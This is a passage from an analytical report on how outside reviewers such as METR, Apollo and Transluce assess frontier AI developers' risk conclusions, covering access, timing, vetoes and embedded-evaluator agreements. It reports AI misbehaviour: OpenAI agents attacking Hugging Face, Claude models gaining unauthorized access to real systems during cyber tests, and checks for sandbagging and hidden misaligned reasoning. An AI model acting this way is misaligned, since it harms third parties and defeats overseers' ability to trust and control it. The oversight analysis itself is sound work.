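| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile of experts); 80% (expert consensus) | Above the lower baseline, below the higher |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert); 54% | Below both |
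| TroubleshootingBench, a new test | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

If a model had to beat experts on every test to count as High, gpt-oss-120b would be below the threshold. If it only had to beat them on most tests, its classification would depend on the baseline for tacit knowledge. It beats them on three of the five tests with the 63% baseline and on two with the 80% baseline. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more, and it does not claim to follow either rule.

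OpenAI lists clearer expert baselines among the recommendations it adopted, but the baselines are still not entirely clear. The 54% on ProtocolQA is a consensus of experts in the card but the 80th percentile in the paper.

OpenAI also lists the request for criteria as adopted. According to the card, OpenAI clarified its criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required component of the assessment. This could mean that OpenAI must run the test, or that a model must pass it to count as High. OpenAI did give METR part of the justification it wanted by explaining that ProtocolQA measures error detection that the other benchmarks could not measure.

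METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had set "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry in advance. This would be a good safeguard against adjusting the standard to fit a result, but OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR hoped that OpenAI would open the thresholds to outside scrutiny in future, and suggested that a developer could at least show them to the public or to reviewers before running the tests.

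METR's discussion of this recommendation originally included a comparison with an early draft. METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, where it called this the one material edit and said that its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI could ask for the edit because METR had agreed to submit its text for approval before publication.

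The removed comparison would have helped readers judge how OpenAI responded on the point most relevant to the verdict. OpenAI may have dropped a more definite rule that was in the draft, or it may have improved vaguer wording. These would be opposite responses to METR's request, and readers can't tell from the public version of the review which one happened. Describing how the criteria changed would hardly have helped an attacker, although OpenAI might answer that researchers write more freely if nobody will quote their drafts.

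### Why the adoption rate is a poor measure of influence

An adoption rate is the number of recommendations a developer carried out divided by the number it received. A measure of influence would also have to account for what the developer would have done anyway and how much each change mattered. For recommendations numbered 1 to n,

adoption rate = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n,

influence = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

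Here a is 1 if the developer carried out the recommendation and 0 if it did not, b is 1 if it would have done so without the review and 0 if not, and w is the effect of the change on the outcome of interest. The adoption rate leaves out b and gives every recommendation the same weight. If OpenAI had already planned four of the eight changes that METR counted as implemented, the adoption rate would still be 47%, but the review would have caused only the other four.

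Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had its own reasons for certain changes. Wallace and colleagues write that they built the dataset of faulty procedures because their initial experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts in this area. They do not mention METR's recommendation in that passage, but the experiments and the recommendation may both have contributed.

OpenAI also cites TroubleshootingBench as part of its response to the request for robustness checks. To build that test, it collected more than 100 unpublished procedures from PhD scientists, had experts check them, kept 52, and recruited 12 other experts to set a human baseline. OpenAI had asked reviewers to recommend only what it could do in 14 business days. This work would have been hard to finish in that time, so OpenAI had probably started earlier.

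The 14-day limit also affected which recommendations reviewers made. A study of whether novices do better in a real laboratory with the model's help would probably take months, so a reviewer who followed the rules would not have recommended one. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the result for others to build on. An adoption rate does not count advice that the developer ruled out beforehand, some of which might have challenged the verdict more seriously.

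Reviewers can affect the rate too. If METR had submitted only its six urgent recommendations, and OpenAI had responded to them in the same way, the rate would have been 83% instead of 47%, even though METR's review would have changed less.

The recommendations also differ in weight and in how fully OpenAI carried them out. Training the model on a new dataset and adding a description of the assumed attacker each count as one item. For the description, METR had asked about the computing power, expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. METR counted this recommendation as implemented, although OpenAI's paper describes a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the card leaves cost estimates for later.

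A developer sometimes can't adopt every recommendation, because reviewers disagree. For example, one reviewer wanted OpenAI to remove ProtocolQA from its thresholds, while METR wanted OpenAI to justify keeping the test there.

Readers can learn more from which recommendations were adopted or declined by considering each one separately. OpenAI's list and METR's account together are strong evidence that the review changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and reported the results. Both organizations describe specific changes, and OpenAI credits the reviewers in its own document.

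### Could the verdict have gone the other way?

OpenAI has published nothing showing that the review changed the verdict or could have changed it. OpenAI may not have had a draft verdict when the reviewers submitted their advice, because the preliminary results came from o4-mini. It also hasn't published how gpt-oss-120b would have scored under the original method or what score would have made it High, and an outsider would need to know both to assess the review's influence on the verdict.

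The retrained gpt-oss-120b was not obviously far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High but treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. In the paper, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology benchmarks, and its average on four automated tests run with SecureBio was similar to o3's. A better way of drawing out its abilities might in principle have raised its scores above o3's, though OpenAI's extra training data did not do so on ProtocolQA.

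The conclusion about hacking had more room for error. OpenAI tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish in five simulated networks, and none succeeded in any network without help. Better plots or clearer baselines were therefore unlikely to change the classification to High.

OpenAI declined a recommendation to remove ProtocolQA, which may have been the recommendation most likely to change the verdict. When METR reviewed the method, ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Without it, OpenAI might have had to explain why o3 was still below High, a classification on which the conclusion about gpt-oss-120b partly relied. By publication, OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench, on which both models also fell short of experts, so removing ProtocolQA would no longer have had the same effect. The reviewer's stated objection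 was that ProtocolQA covered real risks imperfectly, and there is no sign that the reviewer believed the model was High.

Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but that the paper does not make the final determination of risk. In its November post, OpenAI says that reviewers' feedback changed the final fine-tuning process and that reviewers found "decision-relevant gaps", which it then addressed. It does not say that addressing a gap changed a decision. METR's remaining concern about the criteria also casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that it addressed the gaps.

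### Other disposition lists

No other AI developer appears to have published a comparable list in 2025 or 2026, though a limited search could easily miss one in the appendix of a system card. Some documents come close. METR's list of recommendations about Anthropic's staff survey doesn't include Anthropic's answers, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise contains only METR's account of the edits it expected.

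OpenAI has not made lists of adopted and declined recommendations a general expectation either. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they tested, the version of the system they used, how much computing power they allowed and how they checked for misleading results. It does not ask developers to publish a response to the evaluators' recommendations.

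A broader study suggests that attributable responses are uncommon. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues for Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had explicitly attributed to the finding.

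The 86% figure measures public documentation, so it includes cases where a company fixed a problem without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. It also covers findings about models and developers, not recommendations about method. The researchers counted only specific mitigations, such as model changes, new safeguards or access restrictions. OpenAI's improvements to its gpt-oss tests would probably not qualify, even though it documented them unusually well.

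## What reviewers disclose about time, access and the right to publish

Developers rarely explain what they did with an outside finding, but some reviewers, especially METR, publish the conditions they worked under, including when they started, what the company let them see and whether it could stop them from publishing. These disclosures can show that a review came too late to affect a particular decision, or that the reviewer was so constrained that a lack of criticism means little. They hardly ever show that a review changed a developer's conclusion.

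### Review dates and release dates

A review that began after a model's release came too late to influence that release, so it fails what Collier calls a hoop test. The table shows the results of this test for four reviews, based on the publication dates in METR's list.

| What METR reviewed | Model released | Official review began | METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report | May 2025 (Opus 4); August 2025 (Opus 4.1) | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
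| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Before release | 23 October 2025 |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | 5 February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |

The official review of the pilot could not have affected Opus 4's release, because Anthropic had already been offering the model to customers for about three months when the review began. It is harder to rule out an effect from the informal comments, because METR doesn't say when a few of its staff commented as individuals on earlier drafts. They probably did so after May, since Anthropic named the report after the summer of 2025, but some may have commented before Opus 4.1 came out in early August. Even so, Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on the pilot, so there is little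 reason to think the comments affected either release.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report came six days after the model's release, but it could still have affected what Anthropic did with the model afterwards. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%, which a company can do at any time. A company can also restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a late review might lead it to reverse a release decision, though the review cannot have shaped the original one.

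The review of the February Risk Report began a month after Opus 4.6 was released, so it cannot have affected that release either. METR took another nine weeks to publish the review.

Only the gpt-oss review passes the test, since OpenAI had the advice before it released the model. That advice could therefore have influenced the release, but neither organisation's account shows that it did.

A review that comes too late to affect one model's risk assessment may still affect the next one. METR published its pilot review, which included recommendations for future risk reports, 100 days before the release of Opus 4.6, early enough that it could have influenced that model's assessment.

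### Documents, questions and a single interview

Reviewers can only object to what they know about, so their access limits what a review can change. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of the internal team's review. METR also received sample data from earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross the ASL-4 autonomy threshold. At first, only a small METR team could see the material and discuss it with Anthropic's staff, but METR later got permission to share information with the rest of its core staff.

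These documents let METR check whether Anthropic's public argument matched its private one. They were less useful for checking whether both were wrong, because Anthropic had written or selected nearly all of them. METR therefore asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers to METR's questions, so it could look for discrepancies.

Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately and arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose understanding did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

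A single interview is a weak check. Suppose that one of the company's answers is wrong and that a share q of the employees METR might interview would know this and say so. If METR interviews k people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals the error is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each interview has a 20% chance of revealing an error in the answers, ten interviews have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 20% is invented, and volunteers are not a random sample. They may be more candid than their colleagues, or more loyal to the company. METR's one interview is mild evidence that the answers were accurate, and METR deserves credit for disclosing that there was only one.

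For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had withheld from the public and answered METR's questions on more than two dozen points, some after several exchanges. METR pressed Anthropic on unclear statements, but it apparently had no separate way to hear from employees. It does not mention staff interviews in its account of the process.

### The assurance checklist

Some facts about a model are almost impossible for an outside reviewer to establish by testing, such as whether the developer has a better version of the tools or what it rewarded in training. METR covers these with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer must confirm or say it cannot confirm, with a short explanation. METR used a checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and a similar one with Anthropic for the pilot. The table explains some of the assumptions on Anthropic's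 list.

| Assumption the developer is asked to confirm | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Training did not quietly suppress abilities relevant to autonomy or AI research | The model scores low on tests but regains the abilities later |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between the visible pieces of its output | It could work out a complex plan without writing it down |
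| Training did not penalise the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning | Its written reasoning looks innocent because training made it look that way |
| No earlier version of the model has been seen underperforming on purpose | The test results understate what the model can do |
| METR has the tools and settings needed to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR underestimates the model because it used a weaker setup |

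METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the completed checklist. This makes the answers somewhat more credible, because a false answer is riskier for a company if hundreds of people who might know better can see it. METR also asked whether any employee had raised concerns about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

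The main weakness is that the answers can be wrong even if the company is honest. Anthropic looked more closely at its first answer about training pressure on the model's reasoning only because METR asked for details, and found that the answer was wrong. Companies may have made similar mistakes in answers that nobody followed up.

OpenAI gave similar assurances in November 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had shared every known technique for drastically improving the model's performance. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true. METR's finding that the model posed low risk therefore depends partly on OpenAI having checked more carefully than Anthropic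 did the first time.

METR also relied on private information for one of its calculations. It measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To see how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months, METR extended the past trend, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. OpenAI then shared confidential information relevant to the assumptions, and METR concluded that a more conservative limit of 20 hours was justified. Readers can follow the first calculation but can't check the adjustment, because the information behind it is confidential.

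### Working against the clock

The same evaluation shows how little time a reviewer may have with the finished product. METR published this timeline for November 2025:

- On 4 November it received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the next day a connection that displayed the model's reasoning.
- On 7 November it received a second version.
- On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the assurance checklist.
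- On 11 November METR learned that the second version was the final one.
- On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected that version, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR nominally had about two weeks, but only two days passed between the warning about the bug and the preliminary report. It collected most of its published results after the warning. This left little time to investigate anything surprising, though it does not make the results wrong. METR also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, but called the sample very limited and drew no confident conclusion.

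METR had even less time relative to the task in August 2026, when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reported that October that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had planned two days at OpenAI. The investigation grew to six days over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to base their conclusions on the incomplete set.

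Two of the three investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not query the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

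Limits on time and access weaken negative findings more than positive ones. A message in which one agent plans an attack with another is good evidence even if the investigators were rushed. If they find no sign of some other behaviour, that may mean it did not happen, the transcripts were missing, or an AI agent used in the review overlooked it.

### What the developer can remove

A developer can redact its own report or ask a reviewer to redact the review. METR examined the first kind of redaction in both of Anthropic's sabotage reports. It considered how much text Anthropic had withheld, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

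METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic said it had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the public safety label should also have mentioned the security of the company's operations, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. METR found the redactions reasonable on the whole, and they did not greatly affect its conclusions.

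This check covers only text that was once in the report. Anthropic also told METR many things in private correspondence that were never in the report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published them. A developer can therefore keep a troubling detail from the public without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report and mentioning it only when the reviewer asks.

For the reviewer's own text, the terms have varied considerably.

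| Document | Developer's power over the text | Changes that the reviewers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic's publication review under a mutual nondisclosure agreement | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, November 2025 | OpenAI's approval, with a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | None to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
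| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Anthropic's publication review and a general veto | One minor issue made less specific about changes in training between two models |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI's redaction of non-public information | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback |

In 2025, METR had an informal understanding with both companies that they would check its text for confidential information but not judge its conclusions about risk. Both appear to have kept to it. But an informal understanding is less reliable when the results would seriously embarrass a company, and the 2025 results were mostly reassuring, so they did little to test it. METR acknowledged the problem in its note on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

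The Hugging Face report is a harder case because it was unfavourable to OpenAI. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had edited its tone and emphasis in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR had specifically said it did not do this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from what they had disclosed, OpenAI's review had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But emphasis affects what readers remember, and readers cannot compare the published version with the one OpenAI first saw. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when METR removed a comparison of drafts from its gpt-oss review.

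### How an unused veto affects the record

Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, and the veto apparently still applied to METR's May review of the automated research section. Anthropic let both reviews appear, so the veto might seem to have made no difference.

It makes a difference to what readers can infer from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a reviewer finds a critical problem. If reviewers can publish freely, 95% of such problems become public. If the company has a veto, readers might expect only half of them to become public, because the company blocks some reviews and reviewers tone down others. The chance that a critical problem exists even though none has become public is then

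- without a veto: 0.20 × 0.05 ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1%
- with a veto: 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) ≈ 11%.

Readers should find silence much more reassuring in the first case. The second figure depends on how readers expect the company to behave, so it stays the same even if the company has never used its veto and never would. This also hurts the company, because honest favourable reviews become less convincing.

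A veto can also change the text even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften criticism to get it published. Nobody has shown that METR did this in its reviews of Anthropic. But METR and Redwood admitted to a similar pressure in the Hugging Face investigation. They worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. According to Reuters, they said this risk had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This disclosure is useful because readers could not have detected the effect from the report.

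Two facts count in Anthropic's favour. It allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the Opus 4.6 review, that the review was taking place. This gave Anthropic a reason not to block publication, since outsiders could have noticed that a promised document never appeared. METR's May review also severely criticised the evidence in the Risk Report, and it still came out. That criticism is no less credible because Anthropic could have suppressed it, and its publication suggests that the company tolerated a good deal of disagreement. However, neither review rejected Anthropic's final verdict, so they don't show whether it would have allowed publication of one that did.

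METR said in March that it wanted future agreements to limit publication review to redactions. By May it had achieved this for a different kind of document, an industry-level publication. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Control over publication became a more urgent question in September 2026, when AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the access Anthropic had promised, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have editorial independence.

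Evaluators and other researchers then set out what they thought this required in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also asked companies to embed several organisations and let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. Publishing these differences would be especially useful for judging the evaluators' influence, because it could record what the company's employees thought before they reached a verdict.

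On 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

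Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had occurred. The distinction between approving a report and redacting it may be less clear in practice. A contract that Reuters had seen could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and what a company considers confidential may be the information an evaluator needs to support a conclusion about risk.

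METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October. According to Reuters, it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Each condition addresses a weakness in the earlier reviews. METR had completed one staff interview in 2025, and its review of the February Risk Report did not appear until May.

The next day Anthropic announced that METR would receive employee-like access. The company said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

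| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing text. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised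 that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

These terms remove the veto over what METR publishes, so the lack of an objection in its future reports should be stronger evidence that METR had none than it was in March, at least on matters METR could examine. They also make late reviews avoidable, since a team already inside the company can raise objections before Anthropic reaches its conclusion, though Anthropic can still choose not to wait for them.

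SecureBio is in the first tier, which still requires Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights once SecureBio finishes its current review. Until then, an absence of criticism from SecureBio means about as much as it would have from METR under the old veto.

### OpenAI's version of the pledge

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers,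 depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor | Subject | Disclosed time or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; information from staff conversations needs confirmation before publication |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
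| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed for such an assessment |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which give evaluators access to employees but limit what they can repeat. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

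Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. The right lets readers tell whether reviewers found nothing or could not look, though it does not recover the missing information.

Critics quickly objected that all this fell short of what Altman had promised in September. In NPR's report on the programme, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is far from the private interviews METR had asked for, and an employee with something damaging to report might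 well keep quiet.

thezvi welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI's safety research staff, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public pledge.

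OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. The arrangement OpenAI describes fits a pilot, but it is not the employee-level access Altman promised.

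Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes only the first six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results inform decisions to release models. With that information, an evaluator could say whether a test that OpenAI improved on outside advice affected a release decision.

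### Staffing, selection and independence

A small team may not be able to make full use of even generous access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He said readers should treat the findings as those of a pilot.

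A small team can still find serious faults. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both exercises had a narrow target, which suggests that six people are enough to test particular claims but not to certify a whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Krell's objection still applies to anything those claims don't cover.

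The objection about selection is harder to answer. Developers decide whom to invite, and an evaluator who loses access can no longer do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to.

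Companies have some legitimate reasons to vet people who will see trade secrets and security weaknesses. Those reasons justify background checks and conflict-of-interest rules better than they justify letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may interview. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to drop one that disagreed with it, because doing so would attract attention. But a company that picks all its evaluators can still choose organisations that share its assumptions.

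METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It could therefore lose a developer's goodwill without running short of money, but it would still need that developer's cooperation to see anything private.

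Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform at OpenAI, mainly to help OpenAI's staff, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing such an offer is some evidence of independence, but helping a developer improve its models is still a different job from telling the public whether the developer's risk conclusion is right.

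Even with better terms, a company might not listen to its reviewers. Apollo warned in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators can disclose their access and resources, but they may not know how much their findings influenced decisions unless the company tells them.

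## Published conclusions before and after an outside finding

Drafts and private correspondence rarely become public, but developers publish dated conclusions several times a year. In place of a draft, a reader can use the last conclusion published before an outside finding and compare it with the developer's next one.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Record the developer's verdict, with its date and exact wording.
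2. Record the outside finding and the date when the developer learned of it, which may be well before publication.
3. Record the developer's next verdict on the same question.
4. List whatever else happened between the two verdicts that could explain a difference.

The method is weakest at the fourth step, because months can pass between the two published conclusions, and other events in that time might have caused the change.

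The definitions may also change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi noted that Anthropic had replaced simple statements of its thresholds with more detailed ones. The threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A company that concludes "not crossed" before and after such a change has answered two different questions.

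Readers can get even the developer's earlier conclusion wrong if they rely on summaries. In its May review, METR summarised Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research as "very low" risk, although Anthropic's February argument had stated that the risk was low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the rating for that threat stayed at "low". Someone who took the earlier rating from METR and the later one from the commentary would think Anthropic had raised it after METR's criticism, when the difference may only be one of paraphrase.

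### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models by one step. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change on the day the Risk Report came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's first Risk Report rates the risk "very low" |
| July | Anthropic publishes the Claude Opus 5 system card, with the "very low" rating still in force |
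| 15 July | Coverage date of the next Risk Report |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident in its own testing |
| 14 August | Anthropic's second Risk Report rates the risk "low" |
| 1 September | The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps the "low" rating |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section |

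Anthropic might have raised the rating later in the year even without the incidents. Before they occurred, it had assessed Claude Mythos Preview, released between the February report and the summer, and called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors made that model dangerous, but it warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

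In the August report, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. According to Zvi, the argument supports "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

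In August, Anthropic changed its conclusion and mostly kept its argument, whereas with the sabotage reports it rewrote its arguments after METR objected but did not change its conclusion.

The dates fit Anthropic's explanation. The report covers events up to 15 July, but Anthropic also took account of disclosures made on 30 July and 4 August. It may have first drafted a conclusion of "very low" and raised the rating late in the process. No such draft is public, but a late change would explain why the report's argument supports one rating and its verdict is another.

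The other ratings in the report offer a rough control. If Anthropic had become more cautious about everything, all four of its threat ratings might have risen, but only the ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons did. The weapons rating rose after Anthropic discovered the long gap in its own filters. General caution is therefore a less likely explanation for the change in the misalignment rating.

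### Who found the incidents

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, distinguishes between two disclosures. Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after an outside company's misconfigured evaluation environment gave them internet access they were not supposed to have. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test where the institute had intentionally given it internet access. In all four incidents, the testers had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards.

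The three incidents took place in an outsider's test environment, but Anthropic found them itself by scanning roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts. Zvi writes that events at OpenAI prompted the search, and criticises Anthropic for not noticing the incidents earlier. If OpenAI's accident did prompt the search, it contributed more to their discovery than any tester or reviewer of Claude did.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the scan because there were so many transcripts, and the agents missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained another incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

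Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing material for METR, so METR's involvement changed the evidence before METR had read the transcripts or raised an objection. Anthropic might have found the missing set eventually, but its own scan had already missed it once.

The January incident also took place before Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic and METR both judged that model's risk to be very low without knowing about the incident. Knowing about one incident under test conditions would not necessarily have changed either judgement, but the case shows how much a review can depend on what the developer has found in its own records.

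### Testing, review or neither

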